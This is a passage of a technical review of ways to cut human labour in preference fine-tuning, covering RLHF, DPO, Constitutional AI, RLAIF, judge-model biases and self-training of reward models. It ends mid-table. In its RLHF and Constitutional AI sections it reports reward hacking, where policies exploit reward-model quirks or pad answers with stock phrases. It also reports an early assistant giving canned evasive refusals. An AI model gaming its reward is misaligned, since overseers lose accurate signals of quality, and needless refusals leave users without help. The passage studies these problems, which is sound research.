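# Reducing human labour in preference-based fine-tuning of language models: semi-supervised and self-generated feedback

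## How preference-based fine-tuning works and where human labour enters

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A language model that has only learned to predict text from the web can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the untuned model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

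Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one. However, training takes tens of thousands of these comparisons, and someone has to make them. Whether far fewer would be enough depends on how training uses them.

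### The usual sequence

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, people write prompts and good answers to them, and the model trains to imitate the answers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers and later compared answers the model produced (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

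The developer then samples two answers to the same prompt from the model and asks a person to choose between them. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for an early assistant. A crowdworker chatted with the model, picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn and continued from there. For the harmlessness data, the worker tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one instead. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

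The third step turns these choices into a score. A reward model is a model, usually itself a language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") answer, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model's score for answer $y$ is $r(x,y)$, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the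 difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the annotator chose an answer scored 1.2 over one scored 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, perhaps by mistake, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Besides wasting the annotator's work, a mistaken label therefore pushes the scores in the wrong direction, and it does so most strongly when the reward model had correctly scored the better answer much higher.

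In the last step the policy, meaning the language model under training, learns to write answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives to the prompts $x$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers commonly use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this step, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

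The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human preferences. The policy can raise its score by giving better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates. In reward hacking, the training score rises while real quality stays the same or falls. Casper, Davies, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained without the penalty often learn to produce nonsense that scores highly.

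Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and graded it with the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the first rose further and further above the second, so part of the apparent progress came from the policy exploiting quirks of the first reward model. The test could not detect flaws that both halves shared. Their own penalty was tiny ($\beta = 0.001$), and they thought it might be unnecessary. As another defence, they proposed collecting fresh human comparisons of the newest policy's answers, since the reward model had seen few answers that good. They updated the models shown to crowdworkers roughly every week for about five weeks.

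This affects how much human labour is needed, because a set of comparisons describes a particular model's answers at a particular time and loses some of its value as the policy changes.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The idea rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form:

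$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it up or down according to the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its starting point:

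$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,u(y_w) - \beta\,u(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays frozen. The difference $u(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, and it measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began.

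At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training moves the log-ratio to $+2$ for the preferred answer and $-3$ for the other, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss drops to 0.47.

DPO saves computation and a good deal of engineering. It does not save any labelling, because it needs the same preference pairs as before.

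### What people do, and what it costs

People write prompts and example answers, choose between answers, write the rules for choosing, and check the result. Lambert reports that strong models' answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, except on the hardest problems. Prompts for the last step are also easy to generate. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained their policy on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model, and found the two kinds about equally useful. Human comparisons have been harder to replace. Lambert reports that academic studies find model-made preference labels about as good as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

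Writing the rules for annotators takes only a few people, but they must be careful. Buyers and vendors of preference data agree on long instruction documents that cover many corner cases and set priorities. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, and spot-checked the quality of the workers' writing rather than their choices.

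Evaluations commonly use two measures. Pairwise accuracy, used for reward models and other labellers, is the share of preference pairs that a model orders in the same way as the reference labels; random guessing would score 50%. Win rate, used for the finished policy, is the share of prompts on which a judge rates the policy's answer above a reference answer. The judge can be a person but is now mostly another language model, because that costs less. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so a length-controlled version of win rate adjusts for length. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), this adjustment raises the win rate of one model trained with DPO from 12.8% to 17.0%.

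Pairwise accuracy also gives a first idea of what a comparison is worth. For their helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the rough rule

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ now stands for the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, halving the comparisons costs about one percentage point of accuracy, and cutting them tenfold costs about three and a half. The same rule did not carry over neatly to a dataset of summaries, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, the returns diminish steeply, and that is encouraging for anyone who hopes to label less.

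Estimates of the price of human preference labels vary widely. Lee and colleagues estimate that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and can cost as much as $10 to $30. They credit these numbers to Bai and colleagues and to Casper and colleagues, but Bai and colleagues describe collecting data from crowdworkers and give no price, while Casper and colleagues discuss a trade-off between cost and quality without giving a figure. The estimate is plausible for specialists (roughly $120 to $180 an hour, including the vendor's margin), but its origin is unclear. Lambert gives a wider range for 2026, with a single human preference costing about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for a label from a strong model.

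Labelling 61,000 comparisons, about the size of a dataset that many of these studies use, would cost $61,000 at $1 each. At expert rates it would cost between $600,000 and $1.8 million and take 5,000 to 10,000 hours of work. A model could do it for less than $610. Delivery time and quality are also obstacles to using human labels. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as small, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, and warns that buyers will probably throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

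### How far people agree

It would be easy to treat human labels as the truth and everything cheaper as an approximation. The agreement figures do not support that.

The most often quoted agreement rate is 63%, which is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. It rests on only about 320 comparisons, drawn from the helpfulness and harmlessness data together. Bai and colleagues, who reported it, call it poor and suspect that the sample was unlucky. Ouyang and colleagues report higher figures. The contractors who produced their training data, and who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who took no such test and produced none of the data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed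 on 69.0% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone, 66.5% when judging safety alone, and 61.7% when giving a single overall verdict.

The agreement rate between annotators can be used to estimate how often each one is right. A simple model assumes that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators each find it independently with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 63% then means that each annotator is right about 75% of the time, and 77% means about 87%. A reward model cannot be expected to predict one person's label more often than that, so the 72% in Anthropic's rule is better than it may seem. A cheap labeller that matches human choices three times out of four may also be no worse than another human.

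Adding annotators helps correct independent errors, but not errors that annotators share. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct about 85% of the time, at three times the price. But Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, since few of them checked, and adding more people who don't check would not fix that. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that inconsistency among annotators is skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

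Experts can also disagree widely when they rate model answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 model answers to mental-health prompts. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and values under 0.40 normally count as poor. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist defended a coherent but different clinical approach. Because the study used a five-point scale in an unusually hard field, its results can't be converted into a percentage of agreement for everyday comparisons. They do show that some disagreement is not error, and that averaging the labels in such cases gives a result that represents nobody's view.

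Jafari and colleagues also write that most major RLHF papers leave agreement figures out of their methods sections, but the evidence for "most" is thin. They cite Casper and colleagues, who quote rates of 63% to 77% from three papers and urge developers to report annotator consistency, but do not count how many fail to. Still, when a paper gives no agreement figure, readers cannot tell how good the labels are that a method "matches".

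Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made data has little noise but more bias. This seems to slightly understate the bias in human data, given the broken links. The distinction is still useful because collecting more data averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

### Who labelled which dataset

Most studies on saving labour reuse public datasets instead of collecting new comparisons. They hide part of the labels and test how well a method performs without them. The conclusions such a test can support depend on where the labels came from.

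| Dataset | What it contains | Who or what made the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Conversations with an assistant, about 160,000 comparisons | People: crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| TL;DR | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | People: contractors working for OpenAI |
| HelpSteer3 | Pairs of answers to varied prompts | People: annotators for NVIDIA |
| OpenAssistant | Conversations in many languages | People: volunteers, who also wrote the conversations |
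| UltraFeedback | Answers from several models to the same prompts | A model: GPT-4 |
| Skywork | A compilation of earlier public datasets | Mixed: people for some parts, models for others |

GPT-4, rather than people, scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and the usual practice is to pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Lee and colleagues describe the labelled data in their method as human-annotated, but they train on 1% of UltraFeedback, or 611 pairs, whose labels come from GPT-4. This is a fair test of learning from few labels. But if Lambert's rule is right that model labels are less noisy than human ones, a model probably learns more from 611 of them than from 611 human choices, and the saving in human work may be smaller than it appears.

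### Ways to need fewer human comparisons

A developer can have another language model compare the answers, so that people write only the principles it should apply. Semi-supervised methods train a model on a small labelled set, then use it to label a much larger pool of answers. In active selection, people still do the labelling, but only for the pairs expected to improve the reward model most. With statistical correction, developers label everything with a model and use a small sample of human labels to estimate and remove the bias in the model's labels. In self-rewarding training, the policy grades its own answers and trains on the grades. Another approach uses no human preference labels and searches for the set of labels that are most consistent with one another according to a pretrained model.

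## Letting another model do the labelling: Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the training sequence of RLHF but has a language model, rather than a person, compare the answers. The name and the first large-scale version come from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic used a model to make all the labels about harm. The paper's models are now obsolete, but companies still divide labelling between people and models in much the same way.

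Anthropic wanted Constitutional AI to fix a fault in its earlier assistant, which had learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from human labels. That assistant often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Correcting this with human labels would have meant writing new instructions and collecting new data, whereas changing a written rule takes minutes.

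### Constitutional AI, step by step

The method starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. It receives a "red-team" prompt, designed to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an (invented) app. The model then follows a prewritten instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and writes a critique about privacy and the law. Following another instruction, it rewrites the answer to advise against the hacking.

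The cycle can repeat because the revised answer has the same form as the original. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt, choosing one of 16 critique-and-revision instructions at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model helpful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them. More principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. The pretrained model could probably already recognise harm, and the instructions mainly prompted it to use that ability.

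In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A feedback model, typically a plain pretrained one, reads the conversation, a principle, and the two answers labelled (A) and (B). One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B and rescale them to add up to one. If A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.1, the label is $p = 0.75$ in favour of A. This is a soft label, and the reward model learns from it by minimising

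$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

With $p = 1$, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the score gap $\Delta$ grows. With $p = 0.75$, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$, so the optimal gap for an uncertain label is modest. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

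They also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. This improved its accuracy, but the model usually named a winner in its reasoning, which pushed $p$ close to 0 or 1. They therefore clamped $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so that the target gap never exceeded about 0.41. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

The reward model trained on these labels together with human labels for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual. People still did a good deal of the work:

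| Work | Amount | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers for harmlessness | 182,831 comparisons | A model |
| Comparing answers for helpfulness | 135,296 comparisons | Crowdworkers |
| Writing red-team prompts | 42,496, plus 140,335 more | People, then a model |
| Writing helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | Crowdworkers |
| Writing principles | 16 for revisions, 16 for comparisons | Researchers |
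| Comparing the finished models | 18,409 comparisons | Crowdworkers |

With this method, people no longer had to judge which of two training answers was more harmful. They still supplied 43% of the comparisons, and the initial helpful model also depended on human labels.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than the policies trained on human labels alone, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison is not quite fair, because the testers had instructions to prefer the answer that engaged with the question when two answers were equally harmless, while the human training labels dated from a period when the instructions probably rewarded evasion. Since the model applied a newer rule than the human labellers did, the result doesn't show which labeller is better under the same rule.

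The policies could also overfit to the reward model. After too much training, they added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. Rewording some principles to discourage preachy and over-reactive answers seemed to help.

### A direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human labels with model labels. They used PaLM 2 Large to relabel pairs that people had already labelled, taken from the TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each task they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then trained a policy against each. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model.

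The labelling prompt begins with instructions, followed in some versions by worked examples, then gives the source text and the two candidates, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". For summaries, the instructions define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The labelling model first writes an explanation, which the researchers append to the prompt before reading off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. They do this twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, and average the results. If a summary gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its soft label is 0.65.

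With the best prompt for each task, the labeller agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement between human annotators of the same dataset. This comparison probably overstates how well the labeller did, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. They also chose the prompts using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task, so the AI labels still relied on some human labels.

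People then ranked the finished policies' answers. The table gives win rates, with the estimate for answers of equal length in brackets where one exists:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels vs SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| AI labels from a same-size labeller vs SFT | 68% (59%) | not tested |
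| Direct AI scores vs SFT | 74% (65%) | 66% |

Raters judged the harmlessness of each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Correcting for length did not change the order.

Human and AI labels therefore did about equally well on two tasks, and AI labels did better on the third. On summaries, however, correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage over the SFT model. Both trained policies wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the SFT model's, so training on either kind of label had partly led the policy to write more. Combining human and AI labels for summaries did no better than using human labels alone.

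On summaries, the policies trained with human and AI labels tied, even though their reward models differed in pairwise accuracy. The one trained on human labels matched held-out human choices 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. A better labelling prompt raised the AI labeller's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and the resulting policy won 59% of head-to-head comparisons, although its reward model was less accurate than the other prompt's. This is a single comparison on one task, but it suggests that the only way to judge a set of labels is to train a policy on them.

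In the same-size variant, PaLM 2 Extra-Small did the labelling. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels reached 66.4% accuracy. That this is higher than 62.7% is consistent with some of the labeller's errors being random and cancelling out in training, though the two figures come from different test pairs and are only loosely comparable.

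Another variant, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. The labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is its average rating, weighted by probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeller gives probabilities of 0.5 to a 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9, the score is their weighted average, 7.7, which the researchers then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. The reward therefore doesn't depend on comparisons of an earlier policy's answers. Raters preferred direct scoring to the same-size variant 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. However, the labeller has to run on every answer throughout training, so the researchers used the smallest model to save computation. In the helpful-dialogue test, the policy started from this same model, which makes it an early case of a policy judging itself.

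Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices for reading an 830-token prompt and writing a 61-token explanation, doubled because each pair of summaries is labelled in both orders. The human figure uses Google's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, for 304 words. Labelling 92,000 summary pairs would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling, and it does not compare the quality of models trained on AI and human labels for the same money.

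### How judge models err

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the standard measurements of judge models' biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but that judge models also made several consistent errors.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers swap the order of two answers and count how often the model still picks the same one. Zheng and colleagues deliberately used pairs of answers so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 was consistent 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. When inconsistent, all three usually favoured whichever answer came first. Some of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant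 A", since the pattern changed when the researchers renamed the assistants.

Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models ordinary pairs of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always picked the first summary and the small model the second, so a correction designed for one judge may make another judge worse.

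Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the lists in 23 answers without adding information, then put each reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. People also tend to prefer longer answers, as the length-corrected win rates show, so checking a model's judgements against human choices can miss this bias.

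Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers, or answers in a similar style. One test compares a model's win rate when it judges itself with its win rate when humans judge. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher under its own judging and Claude-v1's about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such effect. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to determine whether the models were biased towards themselves, partly because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Lambert reports that several later studies did find self-preference.

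Judges can also be misled by the answers they are comparing. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements, including on problems it could solve by itself. Asking it to reason first cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

### What swapping and repeated votes can fix

A simple model helps to separate these errors. Suppose that a judge reads answers A and B once, and that its log-odds in favour of A are

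$$\ell = q + b\,s + c\,d + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the real difference in quality. The position effect has strength $b$, with $s = +1$ when A comes first and $s = -1$ when it comes second. The length effect has strength $c$, and $d$ is how much longer A is than B. $\varepsilon$ is a random error that changes with each reading. Self-preference would add another term that behaves like the length term.

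Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels $b\,s$ exactly. Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, which still favours the right answer but weakens the label. If $q = 0.5$, $b = 2$ and the other terms are zero, A gets a probability of 0.92 when it comes first and 0.18 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, but quality alone would give 0.62. If the judge gives only verdicts, each answer in this example wins once. Zheng and colleagues count such a pair as a tie, which removes the bias but leaves no preference to learn from. Swapping is still common. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), which studies judges that try out websites before comparing them, presents every pair to the judge in both orders.

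Swapping the order of the two answers does not correct a judge's bias towards longer ones. It can even make a biased judge look reliable, since a judge that always picks the longer answer will choose the same one in both orders.

Repeated votes reduce only the random error $\varepsilon$. Averaging nine independent readings makes the typical random error three times smaller, which helps when the judge is right on average but makes wrong answers more frequent when a systematic error outweighs the true difference in quality. Suppose A is better by 0.5, but B is so much longer that the length term is −0.8. The judge then favours B by 0.3 on average. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1, a single reading favours the wrong answer 62% of the time, and the average of nine does so 82% of the time.

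Repeated votes have given mixed results. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging five written explanations. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations per pair, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and it fell most when the sampling was most random. They suspected that random sampling produced worse explanations. Four samples did about as well as 16, so little random error was left to average out, and more votes would not have helped.

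Pooling different judges helps if their biases differ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small test in which four judge models and a group of non-experts compared a policy before and after training. The trained policy won 63.3% of comparisons by the judges' majority vote and 50.7% by the people's. Its win rate under each individual judge was between 56.7% and 62.0%, so voting moved the result further from the human figure. Most of the gap comes from ties, which people declared in about 41% of cases and the judges in 23%. Among comparisons with a winner, the trained policy won 83% according to the judges and 85% according to the people. The judges agreed with people on which policy was better, but they shared a bias against ties, which voting could not remove.

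Systematic errors need a correction aimed at their cause. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identifies directions in the internal activations of open-weight judges that correspond to position and length bias. Researchers can then switch these directions off, though the same knowledge could let someone strengthen the biases. Statistical correction with human labels doesn't require access to the judge's internals.

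### Who makes the labels now

Anthropic still has its model make preference data from written principles. *Claude's new constitution*, the company's January 2026 announcement, reports that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The announcement does not state how many preference labels people still make or what those labels are for.

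The principles have become much more detailed. The researchers picked the original 16 in what they called a fairly ad hoc way. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), runs to more than 70 pages and mostly explains reasons, with a few absolute prohibitions. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than intended. For example, a model taught to always recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this does not serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Human effort has moved from labelling answers to writing and explaining the standards for them.

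NVIDIA trained a reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 preference pairs. About 50,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, its human-annotated datasets. The rest included pairs that needed no judge, because NVIDIA had induced a strong model to write a bad answer, for instance by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt, and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model. If the stronger model had written the good answers instead, the reward model could have learned simply to recognise that model's writing.

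For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring two answers. As in Constitutional AI, the training data combined human judgements of general quality with synthetic data for safety. The human judgements came from HelpSteer3 and from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a model-comparison site.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a judge compares every pair of answers that the policy writes to a prompt, which for 16 answers would be 120 comparisons. People could not keep up with that during training, so their labels are used to train the judge, and the judge supplies the rewards. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length and gives a bonus to good short answers, to counteract training's tendency to make answers longer.

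Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. A model usually writes the rubric, and a judge scores answers against it. Narrow criteria leave less room for the judge's general tastes, but answers earn no reward for qualities the rubric omits. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported using the average of rubric scores instead of one overall score when training a model for chat. The training mix also included newly collected preference data, though the description of this step does not state who labelled it.

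Some research uses no human labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a stronger "gold-standard" judge supplies the preference labels for all of the roughly 164,000 training examples. The experiment is therefore well controlled, but any bias in that judge becomes part of how success is measured.

Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He also cites studies in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and having a model label most of the others.

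## Extending a small labelled set with unlabelled data: SSRM and SSPO

A judge model's labels reflect its own preferences, which may not match those of the people a developer wants to serve. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found signs of this in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They compared language models' internal activations on preferred and rejected answers from PRISM, a dataset that records annotators' cultural backgrounds along with their choices. The two groups of activations had clearly different centres in a purely pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the standard fine-tuned version of the same model. Such a fine-tuned model may therefore be a poor judge for these annotators.

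Semi-supervised methods learn the standard for judging responses from a small set of human labels. How much human work this saves depends on how many of those labels a model needs before its own labels become useful.

### Self-training and confirmation bias

Self-training is a semi-supervised method that dates back at least to H. Scudder's work in 1965. A model trains on the labelled examples, predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and trains again on both. The predicted labels are called pseudo-labels, and the model that makes them is called the teacher.

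The teacher's pseudo-labels contain nothing it hasn't already learned, so it is not obvious why training on them should help. One explanation is that answers that are good or bad in one respect tend to be so in others. Suppose a few hundred labelled pairs are enough for a reward model to learn that ignoring the question is bad, but not enough for it to learn much about invented facts. A large pool will contain thousands of pairs in which one answer ignores the question, and the model will label most of them correctly. If those answers also tend to contain invented facts, the model can learn to penalise invented facts too when it is retrained on these pairs.

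Mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose the longer answer won in 80 of 100 labelled pairs, partly by chance. The reward model learns to favour longer answers and is most confident about pairs with a large difference in length. Suppose its 1,000 most confident pseudo-labels are then added to the training set, and 980 of them favour the longer answer. The longer answer now wins in 1,060 of 1,100 pairs, or 96%, and the 20 labelled counterexamples have almost no influence. This is confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Arazo and colleagues examined it in a 2020 paper on pseudo-labelling.

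The certainty grows because of the loss function. Suppose a reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better. If it then trains on the hard label "A is better", the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22, and the update moves the 80% towards 100% whether or not A is better. If it trained on its own 80% as a soft label, the gradient would be zero and the model would not change.

Developers can limit the damage by discarding uncertain pseudo-labels, keeping the original labels in every round, and restarting from fresh weights so that old mistakes do not accumulate. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual preferences, restarts the reward model each round and calibrates its confidence using only labelled examples. None of these measures adds new information about what people prefer.

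### SSRM: keeping only the confident labels

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced SSRM, which applies self-training to reward models, in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their reward model takes a prompt and two answers, marked A and B, and predicts which letter comes next. Its confidence is the larger of the probabilities it assigns to the two letters.

The model first trains on the labelled pairs, then labels every unlabelled pair. The researchers keep the pairs it labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, add them to the labelled pairs, and retrain from the original language model for one pass over the data. They repeat this cycle three times. The threshold matters because a model that reproduced all of its teacher's decisions would be no better than the teacher.

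The two main experiments used about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets with the labels hidden on most of them. Some of these datasets, including UltraFeedback, have labels from models. A third experiment started from PairRM, a small existing reward model, and used no new labels at all. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 preference pairs:

| Model | Labelled pairs | Before self-training | After three rounds | Trained on all labels |
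|---|---|---|---|---|
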